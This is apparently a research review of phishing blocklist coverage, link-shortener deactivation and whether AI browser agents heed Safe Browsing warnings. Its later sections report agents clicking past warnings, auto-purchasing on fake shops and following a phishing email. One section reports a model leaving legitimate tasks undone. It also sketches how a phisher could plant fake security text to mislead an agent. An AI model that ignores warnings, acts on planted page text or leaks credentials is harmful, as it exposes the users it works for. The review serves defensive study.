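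In the three-month test, nearly all of the 436 addresses came from Safe Browsing, which Bell checked within ten minutes of each tweet. Google had therefore already listed them when t.co let visitors through, so slow listing does not explain why t.co did not block them.

The 12 percent reflects only part of Twitter's protection. Twitter also stopped users from posting some links, and Bell could test only links that got past this first filter. Tweets contained far fewer blocklisted addresses than in 2017, which Bell takes as a sign that the filter had improved.

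Twitter blocked more than 14,000 addresses during the three months, and only 46 of them were on the three lists. Many of the rest belonged to other shortening services or pornographic sites, and Bell thinks Twitter probably blocked most of them for breaking its other rules.

These numbers are out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated Bell's test of t.co. *What Remains Uncaught?*, a later study, followed a set of malicious links for nearly 11 months and found that Twitter failed to detect about 66 percent. Most of the missed links led to pages made with one of nine website builders, so the figure may not apply to phishing in general. For most of the phishing sites it did detect, Twitter showed a warning but left the link in place.

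*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* found that after 16 hours Twitter had removed more than 70 percent of posts linking to phishing sites on the phishers' own domains, but only 21 percent of posts linking to phishing sites on free website builders. According to a later revision, the warning page seems to have disappeared after Twitter became X in July 2023, although X still removes posts.

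X, however, still tells users on its t.co help page that the service checks links against a list of potentially dangerous sites and warns people who click on a link to one. Only a new test could show which account is right.

If X deletes a post but leaves its t.co link working, the deletion protects people browsing X, but not an agent that finds the same link in an email notification. If the link opened a warning page instead, the agent would encounter it, but the warning would help only if the agent turned back.

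### Deactivation after listing

Shortening services also disable links after someone reports them. Odgerel and colleagues measured how long this took for the ten most abused services. They followed 15 percent of the short links that appeared on the three phishing lists between January 2024 and January 2025. A program visited each link within an hour of its listing, at short intervals for the next six hours, and then every 12 hours for the rest of a month. The researchers counted a link as deactivated if the service had replaced the redirect with its usual error or warning page.

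| Service | Short links on the lists | Deactivated within a month, of those followed |
|---|---|---|
| TinyURL | 1,498 or 1,948 | 156 of 187 (83%) |
| urlz.fr | 1,391 | 42 of 93 (45%) |
| Cuttly | 1,369 | 65 of 82 (79%) |
| Bitly | 1,145 | 208 of 244 (85%) |
| rb.gy | 1,115 | 46 of 93 (49%) |
| Rebrandly | 824 | 142 of 196 (72%) |
| shorturl.at | 809 | 24 of 86 (28%) |
| is.gd | 787 | 18 of 24 (75%) |
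| q-r.to | 643 | 296 of 309 (96%) |
| t.ly | 583 | 26 of 31 (84%) |

The ten services deactivated 1,023 of 1,345 links, or 76 percent. The paper gives the range across services as 24 to 96 percent, but the lower figure, for shorturl.at, seems to be another error, since 24 of 86 is 28 percent.

A low rate is less alarming than it looks because the links that still worked led to pages that were already offline. The researchers found that someone else had removed the page or its domain. They did not measure how long those removals took, so the pages may have been dangerous for some time after listing.

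The median time to deactivation was under 48 hours from listing for every service except is.gd, which had few links to measure. Bitly was among the fastest, deactivating half of its links within 30 minutes. The service q-r.to, which has the same owner as Bitly, had the highest deactivation rate in the table but was one of the slowest.

These medians cover only the links that a service did deactivate. At urlz.fr, rb.gy and shorturl.at, more than half of the links were still active after a month, so the median for all their links would be over a month. The 48 hours are also counted from when the link appears on a blocklist. Even if the service had deactivated Dana's link within half an hour of its listing, that would have been about five hours after Dana opened it.

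Deactivation also depends partly on blocklists. Bitly learns about malicious links from its own detection system, a public report form and partners such as Google Web Risk. A page that Google has missed may therefore get past both Bitly and Chrome.

Reports from the public could fill some of that gap, but their quality is uncertain. Users of Maggi and colleagues' browser add-on flagged 2,577 short links as suspicious, and only two were on any of the four blocklists the researchers checked. Some of the others may have been malicious links missing from the lists, but a service that disabled every reported link would probably break many legitimate ones.

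When a shortening service disables a link in response to a blocklist entry, an agent that already checks every address in the redirect chain against the same blocklist gains little. A fetch tool that doesn't check addresses gains much more, because the disabled link may be the only thing that stops it. The tool doesn't get this protection when the phisher sends the long address directly.

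## How much phishing the lists miss, and for how long

A blocklist's coverage is hard to measure because researchers have to find phishing pages that the list missed. To measure its detection delay, they also have to know when each page or link first appeared, which often only the phisher knows.

Some researchers build their own phishing detectors and check whether blocklists include the pages they flag. Others put up harmless imitations of phishing pages, or collect links from public posts, and wait to see which ones a blocklist adds. Most of these studies cover phishing pages in general, so their figures apply to short links only indirectly.

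### New scam sites in October 2026

*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, which ran from 1 to 28 October 2026. The researchers used a program that clicks through a suspected scam site, fills in its forms with invented details and searches the web for the company supposedly behind it. They found candidates in certificate logs, the public records of the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Of 21.7 million domains, about 553,000 had a working website. The program flagged 4,054 of these, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 by hand.

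As soon as the program identified a site, an automated copy of Chrome with Enhanced Protection turned on tried to open it. Chrome showed a warning for 16.3 percent of the sites. Microsoft SmartScreen caught 15.2 percent, and browser extensions from Malwarebytes and Norton caught 16.0 and 20.1 percent. The four tools combined missed 72.5 percent.

Most of these sites, such as fake shops, loan offers and investment schemes, did not try to steal a login. Chrome warned about 44.1 percent of the 934 sites that did, and 7.9 percent of the rest. This difference is consistent with Google's submission rules, which emphasize copied logos and password requests. Together, the four tools caught 61.2 percent of the login-stealing sites.

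Chrome kept revisiting each site for up to seven days. The results varied widely with the type of scam:

| Type of scam | Sites | Chrome warned at first | Chrome warned within seven days | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company impersonation | 374 | 44.1% | 69.8% | 29.5 hours |
| Tech support | 161 | 34.2% | 58.4% | 43.2 hours |
| Government impersonation | 152 | 27.6% | 44.7% | 52.8 hours |
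| Fake invoices | 205 | 21.5% | 44.9% | 32.1 hours |
| Online purchase | 793 | 12.5% | 26.7% | 95.8 hours |
| Rental | 93 | 5.4% | 21.5% | 128.0 hours |

The median delays must exclude sites that Chrome blocked at once, because nearly two thirds of the bank imitations it ever blocked were blocked at once, and the median for all of them would have been zero. So when a bank imitation gets past the first check, Chrome typically takes more than a day to block it.

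The researchers reported every site to all four companies immediately, so the seven-day figures include the effect of their reports. Google confirmed that the reports helped it identify 83 sites. Chrome's overall coverage doubled to 33.0 percent during the week, an increase of roughly 675 sites, so most of the new warnings may have had other causes.

The program probably missed some scams itself. The researchers checked 2,000 of the sites it had judged harmless and found one scam. If that rate held for all 549,000 such sites, the program would have missed about 270, but an estimate based on one case is very rough.

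### The effect of reporting

*PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2024) describes a similar test from three years earlier. Its detector checked new domains from certificate logs between 28 September 2023 and 11 January 2024 and identified 25,796 phishing sites. The researchers then measured blocklist coverage for a sample of 2,500. Among sites that used no special tricks to avoid detection, Safe Browsing already blocked 50.9 percent and SmartScreen blocked 34.3 percent.

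The researchers reported the sites that each tool had missed. Within a week, Safe Browsing's coverage had risen to 84.3 percent and SmartScreen's to 74.3 percent. Detection took 3.7 hours for Safe Browsing and 5.9 hours for SmartScreen. Some sites used JavaScript to avoid detection, for instance by waiting for the visitor to move the mouse. Safe Browsing's coverage of these started lower but rose from 35.3 to 70.4 percent.

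*PhishLang* did not compare the reported sites with a group of unreported ones, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the reports. Google would have found some of the sites anyway, as it did with about half of the uncloaked sites in Pourmohamad and colleagues' 2023 test.

In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues had more control over the conditions because they made the phishing sites themselves. They put up 2,380 sites on new .com domains, each using one of six filters, copied from real phishing kits, that determined which visitors could get in. They then reported groups of the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations.

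Slides from a talk at SecWeb, a workshop on web security, summarise the results of this 2019 study:

| | Without cloaking | With cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Security scanners loaded the site | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| At least one browser blocked it | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Mean time to blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

About half of the uncloaked sites did not appear on any browser's blocklist, even though the researchers had reported them and scanners had loaded nearly all of them. In Pourmohamad and colleagues' 2020 test, by contrast, desktop Chrome blocked nearly every reported site. Google may have improved between the tests, but the two teams also sent their reports to different places. An organisation that received a report in the *PhishFarm* test may not have passed it on to the companies that run the browser lists.

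Researchers know exactly how many planted sites there are and when each one went online. But because the links aren't emailed to real victims, no recipients report them and spam filters don't process thousands of copies. Blocklists therefore lack some of their usual sources of information, and a planted site might stay unlisted longer than a real one.

To make planted sites more realistic, *PhishTime* copied the technical setup of real phishing sites that the blocklists were missing. It launched 2,862 harmless versions in six rounds over nine months. Repeating the test can show whether a blocklist is getting better or worse. *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, from the anti-phishing industry association APWG, proposes to do this continuously. It argues that evasion techniques used by a few gangs can quickly spread to everyone else. A permanent programme would be especially useful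 to developers of agents, who now have to rely on occasional academic studies.

### Phishing on free website hosts

Certificate logs miss phishing pages made with free website builders such as Weebly or Google Sites, because these pages use the builder's existing certificate and no new domain appears in the logs. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* found such pages through links in public posts on Twitter and Facebook.

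From November 2022 to May 2023, the researchers collected 31,405 phishing pages on 17 free hosts. For comparison, they chose the same number of self-hosted phishing sites (those on the phishers' own domains). They looked up each address every ten minutes and counted how many the blocklists added within a week. They did not report the pages to the blocklists, because some lists publish reports without checking them, which would have distorted the results.

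| Blocklist | Free hosts: coverage | Free hosts: median delay | Self-hosted: coverage | Self-hosted: median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 18.4% | 6 h 1 min | 74.2% | 51 min |
| APWG eCrimeX | 32.9% | 8 h 54 min | 47.9% | 4 h 26 min |
| OpenPhish | 11.7% | 13 h 20 min | 30.5% | 2 h 21 min |
| PhishTank | 4.1% | 7 h 11 min | 17.4% | 2 h 30 min |

The median delays count only the pages that a blocklist added. Safe Browsing listed 74.2 percent of self-hosted phishing sites, with a median delay of 51 minutes. After 51 minutes, it had therefore listed about 37 of every 100 such sites rather than half.

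Safe Browsing's 18.4 percent may be too low. The paper also gives Safe Browsing's coverage for each free host, from 11 percent for WordPress to 68 percent for 000webhost. Weighted by the number of pages on each host, these figures average about 45 percent. Elsewhere, the paper reports that Safe Browsing had listed about 31 percent of the free-host pages within 24 hours, which can't be right if it listed only 18.4 percent in a week. The paper does not explain these differences, but all three overall figures are well below 74.2 percent, so the main finding probably holds.

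Phishing is harder to find on free hosts. In an earlier sample of phishing pages on these hosts, the median age of the domain was 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for self-hosted phishing from PhishTank. Detectors that treat a new domain as suspicious would miss the pages on free hosts. Google had indexed only 4.1 percent of a larger collection, so scanners that look for phishing in search results would also find few. Google Safe Browsing listed only 25 percent of the phishing pages on Google's own host, Google Sites, with a median delay of almost 14 hours.

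Short links share some features with pages on free hosts. A new TinyURL link uses a domain more than twenty years old, and the service already has a certificate, so creating the link leaves no trace in the certificate logs. Blocklists might therefore miss short links about as often as they miss pages on free hosts, but nobody seems to have tested this. The link may lead to a self-hosted site, which blocklists are more likely to include.

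### From first tweet to listing

Bell and colleagues instead collected links first, then waited to see which ones would appear on the blocklists. In October and November 2017, they gathered more than 182 million tweets containing links, from a feed of about 1 percent of all such tweets. They followed each link's redirects and looked up every address in the chain on Safe Browsing, OpenPhish and PhishTank.

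Nearly all the matches came from Safe Browsing. In October, the researchers found 3,273 addresses that Google listed as "social engineering" within a month before or after the first tweet they collected for each address. Most took between 18 and 26 days to appear on the list. In November, they found only 930 such addresses, and the median delay was just over zero days, partly because Google had listed many of them before anyone tweeted them.

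The long delays in October came mainly from seven domains, which accounted for 2,487 of the 3,273 addresses, or 76 percent. When the researchers excluded those domains, most of the remaining addresses had reached the list within six hours of the tweet. The paper says 426 addresses remained, but its own figures leave 786.

A few domains can have this much influence because Google can list a whole domain at once. Suppose a spammer tweets 20 new addresses on one domain every day, and Google lists the domain on the 26th day. The study would record a delay of up to 25 days for each of the 520 addresses, although Google made only one decision. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a newly listed domain can make older addresses look like ones that Google had missed.

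Some of the October addresses may not have been phishing. Google's social engineering category also includes other deceptive content, and many of the tweets used health clickbait to draw visitors to pages with adverts. The figure of about 20 days is therefore a poor estimate of how long Google takes to list a fake login page.

The study also can't measure coverage, because it includes only addresses that a blocklist eventually added. If Google had listed 100 of 1,000 phishing links within an hour and never listed the other 900, the measured delay would be an hour or less, and the 900 would not be counted. Very long delays are missing too. A third of the October addresses that Google listed during the experiment fell outside the one-month limit.

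### When people click

Detection delay matters because click counts for short links suggest that most people open a phishing link within a few days of receiving it. Le Page and colleagues (2018) found that clicks on phishing short links peaked about four hours before someone reported the link. A blocklist that added each link as soon as it was reported would still have missed the busiest period.

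That study measures time back from the report, so it does not show how long after the first message the first click came. It also leaves out short links that nobody reported. Clicks on those links could follow a quite different pattern, for example if the phisher sent them to only a few people.

Bell and colleagues found 376 Bitly links in their October data that Google had listed or that redirected through a listed address. Bitly had recorded 991,012 clicks on them, an average of about 2,600 per link. These counts include clicks made after the listing, when many visitors' browsers would have shown a warning, so they are an upper limit on how many clicks the delay in listing allowed through.

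An account with 3.7 million followers tweeted one of these links on 24 October 2017, and Google added it to its blocklist 18 days later, on 11 November. The link received 276 clicks in the week of the tweet and none afterwards, apparently because Bitly, the shortening service, had blocked it. Bitly therefore seems to have protected people long before Google's blocklist did, but only after all the recorded clicks.

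Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used better evidence of harm than click counts. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, they measured real victims' visits to phishing pages over a year and helped protect tens of thousands of accounts. They concluded that phishers were using gaps in detection to reach a significant number of victims every day. Unlike Bell's method, theirs can include phishing pages that never reach a blocklist, because it starts from visits.

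### Text-message scams

Two recent collections of text-message scams better reflect the way many people receive short links, but neither measures how long a browser's blocklist takes to list those links.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* took 31,288 addresses from screenshots posted on Reddit between 2021 and 2025 and looked them up on VirusTotal. VirusTotal had never analysed 71 percent of them, rising to 90 percent for addresses from 2025. Of the 8,944 addresses VirusTotal had analysed, 64 percent had triggered no scanner warnings.

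These results are worrying, but they do not show that Safe Browsing missed the same addresses. VirusTotal mostly analyses what people submit to it, and Safe Browsing can list a page that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal. Also, some of the addresses belonged to ordinary services such as Google, Facebook and WhatsApp.

Reading links from screenshots also introduces errors, which are probably worst for short links. The researchers extracted the text with software that was a little over 85 percent accurate in a check of 200 images. If the software misreads one character in a short link's random code, it produces a different link, which VirusTotal is unlikely to have on record. The paper concludes that shortened links are especially likely to escape detection, but it gives no separate figure for them.

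Agarwal and colleagues avoided the screenshots by working with a British mobile network. They studied messages that got past the network's filters and that customers reported between March and July 2024. At least one VirusTotal scanner flagged 44.8 percent of the unique addresses. This share doesn't measure coverage either, because customers reported a lot of ordinary marketing as well as scams.

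Their data suggest that short links are more common in messages than on blocklists. Nine of the ten most common shortening services, all but WhatsApp's wa.me, account for 6,462 addresses. That would be about 12 percent of the roughly 54,800 unique addresses in the reports, and a higher share if the 6,462 come only from scams. Short links made up only about 1 percent of Odgerel and colleagues' blocklist entries. The length limit on text messages could explain part of the difference, as could lists that record only the destination, but blocklists may also have missed many of the short links.

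Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier research on abuse complaints. More than 94 percent of the blocklisted domains in that research did not appear on public blocklists until several weeks or months after the first complaint.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give the coverage or detection delay for short links themselves. The closest figures are for Bitly links in tweets from 2017. The newer collection by Odgerel and colleagues can't fill this gap because it consists of links that were already on the lists. Researchers could run a better, fairly simple test by making short links to harmless imitation pages, reporting the short link in some cases and the destination in others, and recording when each address appeared on the lists.

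### Why the figures don't combine

Across the studies, blocklists miss a large share of phishing when first checked, often about half or more, and add many of the missing sites over the following hours and days. They do worse when a page uses cloaking or is on a popular free hosting service. The results shouldn't be averaged, because the studies measure time from different starting points and exclude different kinds of phishing.

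| Study | When the clock starts | What the sample leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | First tweet with the link in the researchers' feed | Links that no blocklist ever added |
| *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* | Researchers find the link in a tweet or Facebook post | Phishing sent only by email or text message |
| Saha Roy and Nilizadeh; Kaur and colleagues | Detector identifies a site on a domain from the certificate logs | Short links and most pages on free hosts |
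| Le Page and colleagues | Someone reports the link, and the researchers count backwards | Links that nobody reported |

Measured detection times can depend heavily on when the count starts. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median detection time of 42.4 days for APWG's list and a mean of 277.3 days. It apparently counts from the domain's registration, which may be long before any phishing, since a phisher can leave a new domain unused for weeks or break into a legitimate site that is years old. Agarwal and colleagues found a delivery scam on a domain that first appeared in 2014 and that several owners had probably registered since. A delay counted from 2014 would be almost useless for estimating how long the scam went unnoticed.

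Studies also differ in what they count as detection. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and looks for others in the same campaign. It found 77,391 new addresses, and 80.5 percent of them were later flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's 90 scanners. That figure isn't directly comparable to Chrome's 44.1 percent in October 2026. A warning from any one of 90 scanners is a far easier standard to meet, and scanners that Chrome doesn't use don't protect its users.

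Three of the largest studies are also less independent than they look. *PhishLang*, *ReDence* and the study of free hosts share an author, Sayak Saha Roy, and all rely on automated detectors to find phishing. If these detectors tend to miss the same kinds of pages as the blocklists, all three studies would overstate the blocklists' coverage.

The 44.1 percent from Kaur and colleagues is probably the most useful figure for someone building an agent today. It is recent, covers sites that steal credentials, and comes from Chrome's strongest level of protection. A fetch tool that only looks up addresses would not have all of Chrome's extra checks, so it might catch fewer of these sites.

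## Whether agents receive and heed the warning

Suppose the blocklist operator adds the phisher's link and login page at two o'clock, and at three a colleague of Dana's asks an agent to work through a backlog of email. The list now contains both addresses, so its coverage and delay no longer matter, but the agent could still end up on the phishing page.

A blocklist may fail to protect an agent because the lookup never runs, its result doesn't reach the model, or the model continues despite the warning. A developer can fix the first problem by adding the lookup and the second by changing what the agent's software passes to the model. A model that ignores warnings is harder to fix, and the surest remedy is probably for the software to block flagged URLs itself rather than leave the decision to the model.

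### Where the lookup has to run

Chrome and many other browsers share Chromium's open-source code. Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation* explains that the browser requests a page and checks its address against the blocklist at the same time. The browser may download the page while it waits, but does not read or display it until it has checked the first address and every server-side redirect. If any of them is on the list, the browser cancels the visit and shows a warning. The phisher's server may still log the request, but neither a person nor a model sees the page.

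With an HTML or JavaScript redirect, the browser checks the next address only after the page containing the redirect has loaded. If the check has not finished after five seconds, the browser loads the page anyway.

Where the lookup runs depends on how the agent opens links.

| How the agent opens links | What has to run the lookup | How the result can reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's own Chrome | Chrome | Chrome's warning appears in the agent's screenshot or page text |
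| In a separate AI browser, such as Comet | The AI browser, if its maker has connected it to a blocklist | The browser's warning, as in Chrome |
| In a cloud browser or a desktop app's built-in browser | That browser, if the company has set it up to do so | The software controlling the browser passes on the warning |
| Through a fetch tool | The tool's own code, before each request | An error message written by the developer |

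Google's agent in Chrome should be in the best position to receive and heed a warning. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says Safe Browsing's real-time scanning runs alongside a separate check of every page for prompt injection. This is Google's description of its own design, so it doesn't show whether the agent stops when warned.

If a fetch tool blocks a URL but reports only that the page failed to load, the model may treat this as a technical fault and retry the link in a browser that doesn't check the blocklist. An error that gives the reason for the block at least lets the model pass it on to the user.

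### Eight agents and one listed page

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, checked whether eight agents showed Safe Browsing warnings. They told each agent to open a harmless test page that is on Google's list and to summarise what it found. They also had the agent come across the link on another page, which made no difference to whether a warning appeared.

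In a separate test, they asked the agents to find the cheapest shoes on a shopping page. One product link led to a site with a self-signed certificate, which is issued by the site's owner rather than by a recognised authority. Browsers normally warn about such certificates because they do not prove who runs the site.

| Agent | Safe Browsing warning | At the self-signed certificate | Maker's response to the missing Safe Browsing warning |
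|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Yes | Asked the user | |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Refused to continue | |
| ChatGPT Agent | No | Page did not load | Dismissed the report |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Refused to continue | Patched |
| Amazon Nova Act | No | Refused to continue | Paid a bounty, still investigating |
| Google Project Mariner | No | Asked the user | Investigating |
| Browserbase Director | No | Continued, having shown no warning | Dismissed the report |
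| Browser Use | No | Continued despite a warning | No reply |

Six of the eight agents, including Google's, showed no Google Safe Browsing warning. The other two, both Anthropic's, showed warnings that came from the browsers they ran in, Firefox and Chrome.

Comet, Nova Act and Browser Use gave no warning even though they all ran on the user's machine. Browser Use is the most surprising case because it gave no warning with either Chromium or an ordinary installed copy of Chrome. The way it starts or configures Chrome probably turns off the blocklist check, which a developer could easily do without noticing.

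Ukani and colleagues tested the agents from the outside, so they couldn't tell whether the URL was never looked up or was looked up and the result lost. They also used only one blocklisted page, which is enough to check whether a warning can appear but not to estimate how many real phishing pages an agent would block.

Perplexity is the only maker they record as having fixed the problem. Their record ends on 2 December 2025, so it would not include later fixes, and some of these products have since changed a great deal. For example, OpenAI's current cloud browser checks for signs of phishing before it shows a sign-in form, though it may not look up each page on a blocklist.

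The certificate test gives a little evidence about whether agents heed warnings. Six agents received a warning, and five refused to continue or asked the user. The sixth, Browser Use running a Claude Sonnet model, clicked through the warning to finish the shopping task. Claude Computer Use also ran on a Claude Sonnet model but asked the user what to do, so the instructions and software around a model may affect its response as much as the model itself does.

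For the two agents that did receive the Safe Browsing warning, the paper does not report what the model did next.

### How many real phishing pages the AI browsers blocked

LayerX, a company that sells browser security software, ran a larger comparison in October 2025. It took the 100 most recent phishing pages from public lists such as OpenPhish and PhishTank and opened them in five browsers. Microsoft Edge stopped 54, Chrome 47 and the AI browser Dia 46. Two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, stopped only seven each.

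Those seven were connection or certificate errors. Neither Comet nor Genspark showed any blocklist warnings, although Comet's settings page listed Safe Browsing as on. Dia made the same decision as Chrome on 97 percent of the pages, so an AI browser can use Google's list about as well as Chrome does if its maker connects it to the list.

A sample of 100 is large enough to show that Comet blocked far fewer pages than Chrome, but too small to rank Edge above Chrome. Edge and Chrome gave different results on about 20 pages. Edge was right on 14 and Chrome on six, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine.

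Comet let through 93 pages, 75 percent more than Chrome's 53. LayerX overstates this gap when it describes Comet's users as up to 85 percent more vulnerable than Chrome's. The 85 percent figure is the difference in blocked pages, since Comet blocked seven and Chrome 47.

LayerX also has an interest in the result. It says its own browser extension catches 98 percent of phishing but does not report how many harmless pages the extension blocks by mistake. However, Ukani and colleagues also found no Safe Browsing warning in Comet that autumn, so the main finding does not depend on LayerX alone.

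Scores for ordinary browsers vary a lot between tests. In an undated Windows test by the British consumer group Which?, Firefox stopped 85 percent of phishing sites, Edge 82 percent and Chrome 28 percent. Firefox and Chrome both use Safe Browsing, so the list alone can't explain the gap between them. The choice of pages, the browser settings and the time between finding a page and opening it could all contribute.

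LayerX later tested ChatGPT Atlas, which stopped 6 of 103 attacks, or 5.8 percent. LayerX compared this with the scores from its earlier test, but gave Edge's score as 53 percent instead of 54. Because the tests took place at different times, the browsers did not face the attacks under the same conditions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. OpenAI has since closed Atlas, so its score is mainly useful as a warning about new browsers.

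All of these scores measure whether a page loaded. LayerX and Which? did not test what an agent did when a browser blocked a page.

### Comet on pages that nobody had listed

Guardio, which sells phishing protection, tested Comet's agent in August 2025. Neither of the two phishing tests in its *Scamlexity* report used a blocklisted page, so they don't show whether AI browsers ignore blocklists, though the report has sometimes been cited as evidence that they do.

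For one test, Guardio built an imitation Walmart shop with an AI website builder and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet completed the purchase, filling in the saved address and card details without asking. In others it refused, or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio does not say how many times it ran the test or how often each result occurred.

The technology news site iTnews also tried Comet and reported in *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* that Comet filled a shopping cart but would not check out with personal and payment details. This does not contradict Guardio's results, which varied, but it suggests that the completed purchases may not have been typical.

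The other test used a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. Safe Browsing had not listed the page, although it had been online for several days. Guardio emailed a link to it from a new ProtonMail address. Comet treated the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and encouraged the user to sign in.

Even a blocklist lookup that worked perfectly would have let both pages through. The Walmart imitation was new and had no victims to report it, and the Wells Fargo page is an ordinary case of slow detection. Guardio showed that Comet's model could not be relied on to detect the fraud on its own.

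Guardio states that Safe Browsing was active in Comet, which seems to conflict with the findings of LayerX and Ukani and colleagues. Guardio's tests don't show which account is right, because an unlisted page loads whether or not the browser checks it. Guardio may have relied on the same setting LayerX saw, which was on but apparently had no effect. If so, Comet would have opened the Wells Fargo page even after Google listed it.

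### How often people turn back

Agents could do as well as people without heeding every warning. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop. People who clicked the link saw either a warning that interrupted them, a small pop-up or no warning, depending on their browser.

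| Warning | Participants | Clicked a phishing link | Entered details on a phishing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, pop-up | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Egelman and colleagues report that 79 percent of people heeded the interrupting warnings, although their table shows 30 of 39, or 77 percent. Internet Explorer's interrupting warning did worse partly because it looked like the browser's certificate warning, which many participants had learned to ignore. The pop-up could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. An agent that fills in a form as soon as it loads could similarly miss a late warning.

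Two participants never read the warning. They thought the website was broken, so they closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times. They were still safe, because the page stayed blocked unless they chose to continue. This kind of block would protect a confused agent that keeps retrying equally well.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics. They used data from real browsing because laboratory studies can make people behave unnaturally. People clicked through 9.1 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings and 18.0 percent of Chrome's. The rates were higher for certificate warnings, at 33.0 percent in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

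Certificate warnings are often false alarms caused by badly configured servers, while Akhawe and Felt considered false alarms from Safe Browsing rare enough to ignore. People seem to have roughly taken this difference into account when deciding whether to heed a warning. Chrome's phishing warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but the extra click did not obviously make people more likely to heed the warning.

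The figures come from volunteers, who may be less cautious than other users. People who click through a warning don't necessarily give away a password, since some may only want to look at the page.

Later evidence is less precise. Engedy (2016), a Chromium developer, reported in *Intent to implement* that many users were continuing past warnings about deceptive content embedded in websites. The team planned to keep the warning but also block some of that content. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored a real warning. Better warning designs had raised the share of people who turned back. The remaining reasons for continuing varied with the situation, and habit no longer stood out as the main one.

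People therefore turn back at most phishing warnings, perhaps four out of five or more. No comparable figure seems to exist for agents. In the test by Ukani and colleagues, one of the six agents continued past a certificate warning. That is a lower proportion than among people in 2013, but six agents are too few for a reliable comparison.

### A warning as input to a model

The closest larger test, *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026), gave seven models made-up passwords and personal records for fictional services and recorded what the models submitted to imitation websites. In one type of case, a simulated certificate warning appeared before the login form. The models received the page's address, text and form fields, and could open pages and submit forms.

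The table shows how often each model gave away information in these cases. In some tasks, the model was told to sign in at a particular address, while in others it was only asked to sort an inbox.

| Model | Told to sign in | Sorting an inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.2% | 6.2% |
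| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.2% | 50.0% |

There were only 32 warning cases with a sign-in request and 16 with an inbox, each repeated three times, so small differences between models mean little. The inbox figures are also low partly because of inaction. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted nothing in 88.3 percent of the legitimate inbox tasks, including ones it should have completed.

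The range from 0 to 81.2 percent still suggests that whether a warning works depends heavily on which model reads it. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose much of the protection without changing anything else.

When told to sign in, GPT-5-mini gave information away more often after a certificate warning than on a page with a misspelled domain, where it did so 37.5 percent of the time. This is probably because the warning cases used the service's correct domain, so a model that checked only the domain would have found nothing wrong. Dana's login page would have an unfamiliar domain, and a Safe Browsing warning there would explicitly mention phishing. These models might therefore do better with a phishing warning than the table suggests, but nobody seems to have measured this.

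Ahmed and colleagues also gave the models a tool that compared an address with the organisation's official domain. This works like a blocklist lookup whose result is only advice. Across all types of phishing in the sign-in tasks, the tool cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9 to 18.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 31.2 to 12.5 percent. Some of the remaining leaks were on unencrypted pages at the correct domain, which the tool could not recognise as dangerous. Such pages made up 12.5 percent of cases and could account for all of Sonnet 5's remaining leaks.

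Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still leaked in 62.5 percent of cases with the tool available. The tool's advice helps most models, but it can't protect a model that fails to call the tool or fails to act on the advice.

A model can also act on warnings too readily. *RiOSWorld* (2025) tested older models that operate a computer and found that misleading text on the screen led to unsafe behaviour in almost 90 percent of cases. The models acted on warnings and notifications without checking whether they were genuine. Such a model might obey a fake warning telling it to sign in again to secure the account as readily as it would a real phishing warning.

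### Warning pages from shortening services

A link shortener's warning page may look much like Chrome's but could affect an agent quite differently. This is an inference from how the pages work, since no test of it seems to exist.

Chrome's warning comes from the browser itself, so the agent's software can detect that the visit failed. A shortening service's warning is an ordinary web page, usually with a link to the destination, so the browser treats the visit as successful. Unless the developer has planned for such pages, the only sign of danger is the text that the model reads.

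*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains how software that turns a web page into text for a model removes distinctions that matter to security. For example, an outside advertisement and a shop's own checkout button both become text. A warning from Bitly would also become ordinary text, so the model would have to work out who wrote it and whether to believe it.

Developers also train models to distrust instructions in web pages, as a defence against prompt injection. A well-trained model could therefore treat "do not continue to this site" as untrusted text. A phisher could exploit a model's uncertainty about which security messages are genuine with a page claiming that a scan had found the link safe.

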